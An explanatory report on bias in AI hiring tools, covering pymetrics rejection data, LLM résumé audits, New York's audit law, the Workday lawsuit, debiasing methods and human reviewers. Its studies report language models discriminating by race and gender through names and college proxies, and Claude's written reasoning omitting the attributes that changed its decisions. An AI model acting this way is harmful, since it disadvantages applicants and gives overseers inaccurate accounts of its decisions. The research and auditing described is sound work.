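Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some affected applicants and positions. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for Black applicants.

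The records also cannot show why the gaps arose. The company tried to remove adverse impact from every model before clients used it, and outside researchers funded by the company confirmed that it had trained seven models under such a constraint. The people who applied for a given job may have differed from the people in the company's tests. The groups may also have differed in something the job required, as in the earlier example of the licence, but the researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the work. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law. Much then depends on whether the test serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory test would serve it as well.

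### Rejected by every employer

Someone who applies to several employers expects several separate chances. If the decisions really were separate, and the positions rejected shares *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on of their applicants, the chance of failing everywhere would be:

chance of rejection from all *k* positions = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

If applications were rejected independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), but in the records 10% were. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. These estimates are rough because rejection rates vary between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and still found more of these systemic rejections than chance predicts, however many positions people had applied to.

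The main cause is probably that pymetrics reused people's results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a poor result also counted in their applications to other employers during that time. In 142 pairs of employers, both companies used the same model, so anyone who applied to both got the same score twice, but very few people did.

Some of the overlap could be legitimate, since good recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers counter with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections from different employers overlapped about as much as chance would predict. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for employers to reject in common.

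Better evidence comes from a simulation in which 495 pymetrics models assessed 939 real applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so by the vendor's own standard, nobody was unsuitable for every job. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants chose at random among positions connected to their own through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

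Employers that use a language model can each write their own prompt, which might make their decisions less alike. Buying from different companies may help less than expected. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers can reject the same people, especially when the models share training data or a base model.

### Language models on real candidates

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real hiring records to compare nine language models with Match Score, a product of the hiring software company Eightfold. All the authors work for Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

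They took roughly 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and had each model score how well the candidate fitted the job. They counted a candidate as successful if he or she had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. The accuracy column below gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the impact ratios, they used each model's median score as the cut-off and compared the least selected group with the most selected.

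| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

These racial gaps measure something different from those in the name audits, which look much smaller. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares the pass rate of Native American candidates (59.3%) with that of Asian candidates (76.6%). Black candidates passed 65.9% of the time and white candidates 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. Using the lowest pass rate among seven racial groups also makes a low ratio more likely by chance. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, which includes the threshold.

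The models never saw a name, so the gaps must come from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect proxies for group membership or real differences in how well candidates fitted the jobs they had chosen. The study does not report how often each group succeeded, which would help to separate these explanations. Anzenberg and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gaps to bias in the language models.

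Their claim about accuracy has a similar weakness. Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the language models received only a prompt. If recruiters had also seen Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, the product would have helped create the outcomes it predicted. The study does not address this possibility. Its advice to audit a general-purpose model before using it for hiring is sound, but employers could not rely on its ranking until an independent team had repeated the comparison with newer models.

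### What New York City makes employers publish

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated software tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use it, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

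The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, it must report the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law does not require figures on age or disability, and auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the calculation covers only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups.

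A published ratio based on the median can also understate the disparity in who is selected. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so the published ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the selection rates are about 11.8% and 8.3%, and the ratio is 0.70, which fails the rule.

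Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Those reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions, so the lack of an audit does not prove that a company broke the law.

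Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. The figures are hard to interpret, partly because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers and kinds of job. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses, so an applicant who read one company's report may have seen results mostly for people who applied elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues criticize the city's guidance for the same reason, because it appears to tell auditors to pool all the data before they calculate a ratio.

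Auditors may use test data when real data is too scarce. About a sixth of the reports did so, and in some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which makes the results useless for judging the tool.

Missing answers about race and sex are a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if everyone with missing details belonged to a single group:

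lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

If a tool selects 50 of a group's 100 known applicants and the highest selection rate for any group is 60%, the published ratio is 0.83. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the group's true rate could be as low as 50 ÷ 200 = 25%, if they all belonged to the group and were rejected, or as high as 150 ÷ 200 = 75%, if they all belonged to it and were selected. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.25. By this deliberately extreme method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

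The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

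### The case against Workday

A lawsuit can force a vendor to hand over records that no local law requires it to publish. The most important US case about automated screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he made over 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that screened candidates with Workday's software, and that some rejections arrived within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have signalled his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

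The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.

A June 2026 ruling widened the possible consequences for vendors. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the court let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations in California. The court also held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. It dismissed a late claim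 about Asian American applicants but allowed a disability claim based on the idea that software could infer illness from proxies such as employment gaps.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records contain no age data. HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact.

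Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them, so they would report these outcomes whether or not the features had an effect. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants at both groups of employers.

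A hearing on both requests will take place on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Federal, state and European rules

The US government has been withdrawing its support for the disparate impact theory of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own algorithmic adverse impact guidance, which it later deleted. A vendor whose software fails the four-fifths rule now has less reason to expect a federal investigation, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue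 under the theory.

Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer there can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the choice.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems and employers who use them will have duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties, the Act's main safeguards for job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

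### Who can see the records

None of these rules gives outside researchers the kind of data Bommasani and colleagues used. A single employer's files don't show whether other employers also rejected the same people, and the summaries that New York requires contain only group totals. The pymetrics study was possible because the company agreed to share individual records, under a contract that did not let it edit or block the research. The researchers had to keep company information confidential, and their access ended in December 2025.

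They recommend that legislators consider making such access compulsory, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. When access is voluntary, vendors have a reason to refuse it. Pymetrics asked applicants about race where its clients allowed it and shared its records, which made it possible for others to find adverse impact in its models. Bommasani and colleagues warn that their results may discourage other companies from asking about race or sharing records.

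## Can instructions, anonymised applications or changes inside the model remove bias?

Debiasing is any method meant to stop a model's judgements depending on a protected attribute such as race or gender. An employer can tell the model to ignore the attribute, delete whatever reveals it from the application, or use a model with altered internal calculations. Instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in simple tests, but large gaps returned when the prompt described a real company. Altering the internal calculations removed most of those gaps in the four models researchers tried it on, although in some it also changed how many applicants passed.

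### Telling the model to ignore race and gender

For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model write 70 scenarios that each called for a yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer. They then varied the age, race and gender of the person in each one. Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people, but adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of these differences. In one version, the researchers told the model that it was "really really important" to ignore demographics, ruled out discrimination in either direction and warned of legal consequences.

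Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, later found a weaker effect when they gave adapted versions of the same scenarios to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, with five anti-bias instructions. The best instruction combined rules about equal treatment, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. It reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average, so a difference of ten points would shrink to about seven.

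The instructions also worked less well when only a name suggested the person's background and gender, cutting the difference by about 9% on average, compared with about 15% when the prompt stated them. Part of the remaining difference may be instability, because Huijzer and Chen compared the highest and lowest groups separately in each scenario, so differences in opposite directions could not cancel out.

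### When the prompt describes a real company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt is closer to what an employer would write. They took more than 100 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions: a short reminder of discrimination law, the strong warning from the 2023 study, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of fairness principles that warned against favouring candidates of any race.

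The researchers first used a basic prompt, then added Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table averages the results over the four instructions. As in the earlier table of fourteen models, a negative gap means the model favoured Black applicants or women.

| Model | Advanced, basic prompt | Advanced, with Meta's details | Race gap, basic prompt (points) | Race gap, with Meta's details | Gender gap, with Meta's details |
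|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | −1.1 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | −0.5 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | −1.1 | −6.6 | −6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −1.9 | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | −0.5 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | +0.7 | −10.3 | −2.6 |

With the basic prompt, the models advanced between 75% and 95% of applicants, which left less room for a gap. Some of the bias that seemed to appear with the company details may therefore have been there already, hidden by the high pass rates. High pass rates can't be the whole explanation, because the race gap also differed between two prompts with which Claude advanced about 82% of applicants. The gap was 1.4 points with the basic prompt and the strong warning, and 7.5 points with Meta's details and the request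 to check assumptions.

These gaps run in the same direction as most of those that Gao and colleagues found in newer models, although Gao and colleagues' gaps were smaller. Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which was one possible cause. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks don't identify what causes the gaps.

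Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gaps to between 0.1 and 3.8 points in three commercial models. The gaps grew again, to between 4.6 and 7.8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (For Claude, these two tests used the older 3.5 Sonnet, because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the stricter rule.)

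Under the top-10% rule and one of the four instructions, GPT-4o advanced 14 of 222 applications with white names and 28 of 222 with Black names. The callback gap is 6.3 points, but the impact ratio is 0.5.

### Deleting the name but keeping the college

An employer can delete applicants' names, which removes the most direct cue but leaves proxies such as a college. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding a single line to anonymised résumés, listing active membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, with one of each kind in both Washington and Atlanta.

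When the prompt included Meta's details, all four downloadable models favoured the candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, by average gaps of 2.3 to 7.6 points. The 7.6-point gap is about two thirds the size of the largest gap between names, and it would have remained even if an employer had removed every name, pronoun and photograph from the applications.

The researchers acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than their racial makeup. A model might respond to a college's reputation in technology or to what its alumni tend to study. The same ambiguity affects the plaintiffs' argument about Morehouse in the Workday case. Deleting colleges as well would remove this proxy for race, but also information that some employers have good reason to want. Other details, such as a volunteer job or a neighbourhood, might still act as proxies.

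The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias either. In conditions where the decisions of three commercial models showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also checked Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason at length, and its reasoning mentioned neither attribute on the 63 résumés where its decision changed with the name or pronouns.

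In one of these cases, Claude assessed the same résumé, with about 20 years of mostly military IT experience, under two names. Both times, it noted that the experience came from government work and that the résumé's format could be better. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, calling the skills transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, citing the format and the lack of experience at modern technology companies.

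### Having a model rewrite the text

Wording can influence a judgement even when the document contains no proxy for race or gender, so some researchers have asked the model to neutralise the text before judging it. In the most thorough recent test, *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced neutral phrases with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" on it in the altered one. Test results and vital signs stayed the same.

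Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between four levels of treatment for each patient. Stigmatising language moved all nine towards less intensive care, though by very different amounts. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant change, and more sentences produced a larger one. The researchers also varied each patient's name, age, gender and race, but these had far less effect than the wording. Anonymising the notes would therefore not have removed the larger effect.

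Two remedies were tested on the most affected model for each disease. Letting the model reason for as long as possible reduced but did not remove the effect of stigmatising language, and it helped less when the note contained many stigmatising phrases. The other remedy gave the model definitions of stigmatising language and told it to rewrite the note neutrally, keeping all the clinical information, before choosing a treatment based on its own version. This worked less well than reasoning.

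Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise the language that influences them. The models may also have kept some loaded phrases because the wording seemed to contain clinical information. In one of the study's pairs, "frequently overuses oxycodone" and "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" arguably describe different behaviour. The scores show that the wording changed the decision, but not which decision was right, because more intensive treatment isn't always better.

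Résumés and reference letters raise the same difficulty. Keita and colleagues traced much of the gender gap in salary estimates to descriptive wording, so rewriting these documents in neutral language might narrow the gap. The medical results are a reason to test whether rewriting changes the estimates before relying on it.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every piece of text and passes to the next layer. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as gender, correspond to a direction in which these numbers can change. Shifting the activations along the gender direction makes later layers process the text as if it were more about a man or more about a woman, depending on which way they are shifted.

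The method first has to find that direction. The researchers gave the model scenarios based on the 2023 study, some about white people and some about Black people, and averaged the activations for each group in each layer. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number by its usual spread, σ, so that a few very variable numbers would not dominate:

*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ (σ + 0.0001)

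The tiny constant prevents division by zero. They then scaled *d* to a length of 1, which gives the direction *u*. The position of any list of numbers *v* along this direction is *v* · *u*, which means multiplying each number in *v* by the matching number in *u* and adding up the results. The neutral point *b* is halfway between the positions of the two groups:

*b* = ½(*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

Whenever the model reads a new application, the method moves its activations to that point and leaves everything else about them unchanged:

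*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

If the two groups average +3 and −1, the neutral point is +1. An application at +4 moves down by 3, one at −2 moves up by 3, and both end at +1. Later layers can then no longer use position along this direction to distinguish the two applications. The researchers did this for race and gender at the same time, in every layer and for every piece of text.

A simpler method sets the position to zero, but this can do damage if zero is far from the values the model normally computes. For example, if the groups averaged +50 and +46, they would be only 4 apart, but both would be at least 46 from zero. In early trials, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers with the position set to zero, which is one reason the researchers used the midpoint.

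The next table shows the edit's effect when the prompt contained Meta's details, again averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | White applicants advanced: before | After | Black applicants advanced: before | After | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 33.2% | 45.5% | 32.7% | −0.10 |
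| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 79.1% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 86.5% | 85.1% | 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 66.9% | 58.6% | 67.1% | −3.71 |

The race gap fell below one point in all four models. The largest remaining average gender gap was 2.4 points, in Mistral. The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges to at most 2.1 points, even though the researchers had found the directions without using any information about colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to the race a college suggested, not only to the college's reputation.

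The edit closed the gap differently across models. In Mistral, white applicants' chances barely changed and Black applicants' chances fell to the same level. In Gemma-3 12B, both groups' chances rose, so the model advanced 67% of all applicants instead of 54%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. This fits Mistral, but removing a preference for Black applicants doesn't explain why more Black applicants passed in Gemma. An employer who made this edit to Gemma would have a more equal but noticeably more lenient screener, and no set of correct decisions to show which level of strictness was right.

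Under some individual instructions, the gaps were larger than the averages, reaching 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender. Some of these are probably noise, since each instruction was tested on only about 220 pairs. If changing the name still changed 5% of decisions, an audit of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more (2.8 × √(0.05 ÷ 222)). The study is strong evidence that the edit removes gaps of ten points, but weaker evidence about how much bias remains.

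Any disturbance to a model's activations might change its answers, so researchers can check an edit by repeating it with a random direction. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a related method in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They subtracted directions associated with four families of bias, including social stereotypes and the habit of picking the first option. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but random directions also reduced it, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Llama lost less than a point on average across 25 other tests, whereas Qwen lost 19 points with the strong setting needed for errors of judgement and 0.3 with the gentle one used for stereotypes.

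Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with random directions. However, a general disturbance is unlikely to explain their results for Mistral, because it would have had to lower Black applicants' chances by 13 points while barely changing white applicants' chances or the model's general knowledge.

The method also has practical limits. It needs access to the model's internals, so an employer who uses GPT or Claude through the developer's service can't apply it. Someone must also decide in advance which attributes to neutralise. The study covered Black and white applicants and men and women, but not age, disability or any other racial group. Names may also influence decisions in other ways. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used the same kind of résumé test and found that pushing activations along a direction for expertise noticeably changed hiring rates in every model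 tested.

### Does reducing one bias make another worse?

An edit that targets gender could also disturb what a model has learned about religion or occupations, because these subjects often appear together in its training text. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested for this spillover by applying four debiasing methods to ten small models. The researchers targeted race, gender, religion or profession in turn, and measured all four kinds of bias each time. One method was an instruction, two removed a direction from the model's activations, and one, BiasEdit, changed some of the model's weights.

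They used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each come with three possible next sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", one sentence fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. A coherent model finds the irrelevant sentence least likely. An unbiased model prefers the stereotype half the time. The main score combines the two:

score = coherence × min(stereotype share, 100 − stereotype share) ÷ 50

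The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for biases that the method had not targeted got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements.

The score can worsen even when bias falls, because it also depends on coherence. Suppose a model has a coherence of 90 and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time, so it scores 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype share to 55% but coherence to 75, the score falls to 75 × 45 ÷ 50 = 67.5, although the model is less biased. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, so the 31.5% includes lost coherence as well as new bias. The stereotype share rose in some untargeted categories, but the largest changes were in religion, for which the benchmark has only 78 examples.

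Spillover can also reduce bias. In *CogBias*, a direction learned from one family of biases reduced the other families almost as much as directions learned from those families did. The models that Chand and colleagues tested had between one and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smaller models lost more coherence, so the results may exaggerate the danger for larger models. They still give an employer who has reduced a gender gap good reason to measure the race gap again.

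### Methods borrowed from psychology

The best recent results on bias benchmarks come from *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), which adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures for a model. To replace a stereotype, for instance, the model recognises that a statement relies on one, reflects on why it may be wrong, and substitutes a judgement based on evidence. Using other techniques, the model might respond to the claim that women are too emotional to lead by thinking of a woman who led a country calmly through a crisis, or by imagining how a woman in charge experiences the stereotype.

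The researchers applied these procedures by putting a worked example in the prompt, training the model on 500 examples, or having the model answer first and then revise its answer by following the steps. They compared these three approaches with eleven earlier debiasing methods on five benchmarks, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion.

Revision with training and revision without it had the two best average rankings for every model. At best, the remaining bias averaged 2%, with 90% accuracy on reasoning questions. Some earlier methods brought bias as low but weakened the model's reasoning much more. The procedures also worked on new subjects. After learning from examples about gender alone, the smaller Llama model showed up to 14.8% less bias on other subjects.

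Training alone reduced bias only modestly. Most of the reduction came from asking the model to revise its answer. Employers can do this without access to the model's internals, but every decision then takes two steps.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on seven models and also found that prompts worked better than training. Some questions had no right answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user in the same office is more productive. GPT-4o-mini avoided the stereotype 47% of the time when asked plainly and 92% of the time when told to think step by step about avoiding bias. Llama 3.1 avoided it 52% of the time when asked plainly, compared with an average of 78% with the four kinds of prompt and 60% with the four kinds of training. One form of safety training lowered the score of all four models that received it.

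### Do benchmark gains carry over to decisions about people?

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model repeats a stereotype stated in the question, but a résumé doesn't state one. Several of the psychological procedures start by asking the model to recognise a stereotype, and a model that has just written two neutral sentences about a candidate's IT experience has nothing obvious to recognise. In the tests with company details, the models never mentioned race or gender in their reasoning, even when their decisions depended on them. Revision might still help by making the model weigh the evidence again, but a benchmark score can't show whether it does.

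The scoring differs as well. Xu and colleagues count an answer to the office question as unbiased if it refuses to choose or picks the wheelchair user. A model that always picked the person the stereotype disfavours would get a perfect score. In hiring, the same pattern would be a bias in the other direction, like the preference for Black and female candidates that appeared with the company details. A model that always refused to choose would also get a perfect score, but an employer with one vacancy and two applicants needs a decision.

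Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence consists of benchmark scores, and that the models may only have become better at producing answers that score well. Besides the five main benchmarks, they tested some open-ended writing, but not decisions about applicants, patients or students. Their method is promising enough to test on such decisions.

Karvonen and Marks tested the same four instructions on the same models while changing the rest of the prompt. The instructions that worked with the basic prompt did not work reliably once company details were added. Their edit inside the model held up under a harder test. It used directions learned from invented scenarios, yet still worked on real résumés with details from two companies. But these tests were also audits, and they covered only one kind of job and didn't include detailed job descriptions.

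Real applicants can differ from any test set. The screening company pymetrics constrained its models before clients used them, but some positions showed adverse impact. An employer that adopts any of these methods would need to repeat both the name audit and the test for merit before and after the change, using its own prompt and usual selection rate.

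## Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

In experiments, human reviewers often follow a biased recommendation. How much the bias affects their decisions depends on how they receive the advice and on whether they have other reasons to prefer one candidate. No debiasing method reliably closes every gap, so many employers count on a person to catch the model's errors. Much official guidance makes the same assumption, and European data protection law and the AI Act both rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

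### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 members of an online research panel to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper). In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any shortlist that included him, so every remaining shortlist had two people from one group and one from the other.

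All the candidates were men. Their names and their membership of student and heritage associations signalled their race. A green tick or a red cross showed each candidate's supposed AI recommendation, which the researchers had set themselves. Each participant first judged a scenario without advice, then three more with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The moderately biased advice either copied or reversed the preference for white candidates that three embedding models had shown on the same résumés. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

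The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white candidates instead of one, averaged over the three comparison groups.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
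| Moderate, for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices without advice did not differ significantly from their choices with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured white candidates about as often as the advice did. Their choices differed significantly from the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then they followed it roughly 85% to 90% of the time.

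The 90% figure is not a selection rate, because every shortlist included at least one person from each group. If *p* is the share of shortlists with two white candidates:

white candidates' selection rate = [2p + (1 − p)] ÷ 2 = (1 + p) ÷ 2

other candidates' selection rate = [p + 2(1 − p)] ÷ 2 = (2 − p) ÷ 2

callback gap = p − ½

With *p* = 0.904, the callback rates are 95.2% and 54.8%, which gives a gap of 40.4 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, the gap for the same jobs was less than one percentage point.

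### Did participants' own attitudes matter?

Participants also took an implicit association test about racial groups and high or low status. On average, they linked white people with high status more readily than they did any other group. But their individual scores, stated beliefs about race and status, and hiring experience did not predict whom they chose.

Half of the participants took the test before they saw any résumés. In well-paid jobs, this group chose Black and Hispanic candidates about 13 percentage points more often than those who took it afterwards. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between taking it first and taking it afterwards was significant. The result combines all the kinds of advice, including no advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased advice.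 A short test before screening may be worth trying, but employers shouldn't rely on it.

Biased recommendations could still sway participants who later called them unimportant. In this group, severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily notice a bias they already know about. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the ratings.

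### How far the result carries to real hiring

Because the four candidates were equally qualified, the experiment is a clean test of whether the model's recommendations influence people, but a weak test of whether people correct them. Participants could reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie, since it never led them to a worse candidate. The model never recommended a clearly worse candidate over a better one, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed such a recommendation.

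Even the moderate bias was large. If a model selects from equal numbers of white and other applicants, and 73.7% of those it selects are white, its impact ratio is 26.3 ÷ 73.7 = 0.36. The name audits of recent chatbots found no average disparity close to this size.

No real job was at stake, and only some of the participants had ever hired or managed anyone, although the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls them recruiters. The researchers used AI-written résumés instead of real ones, which gave them more control, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

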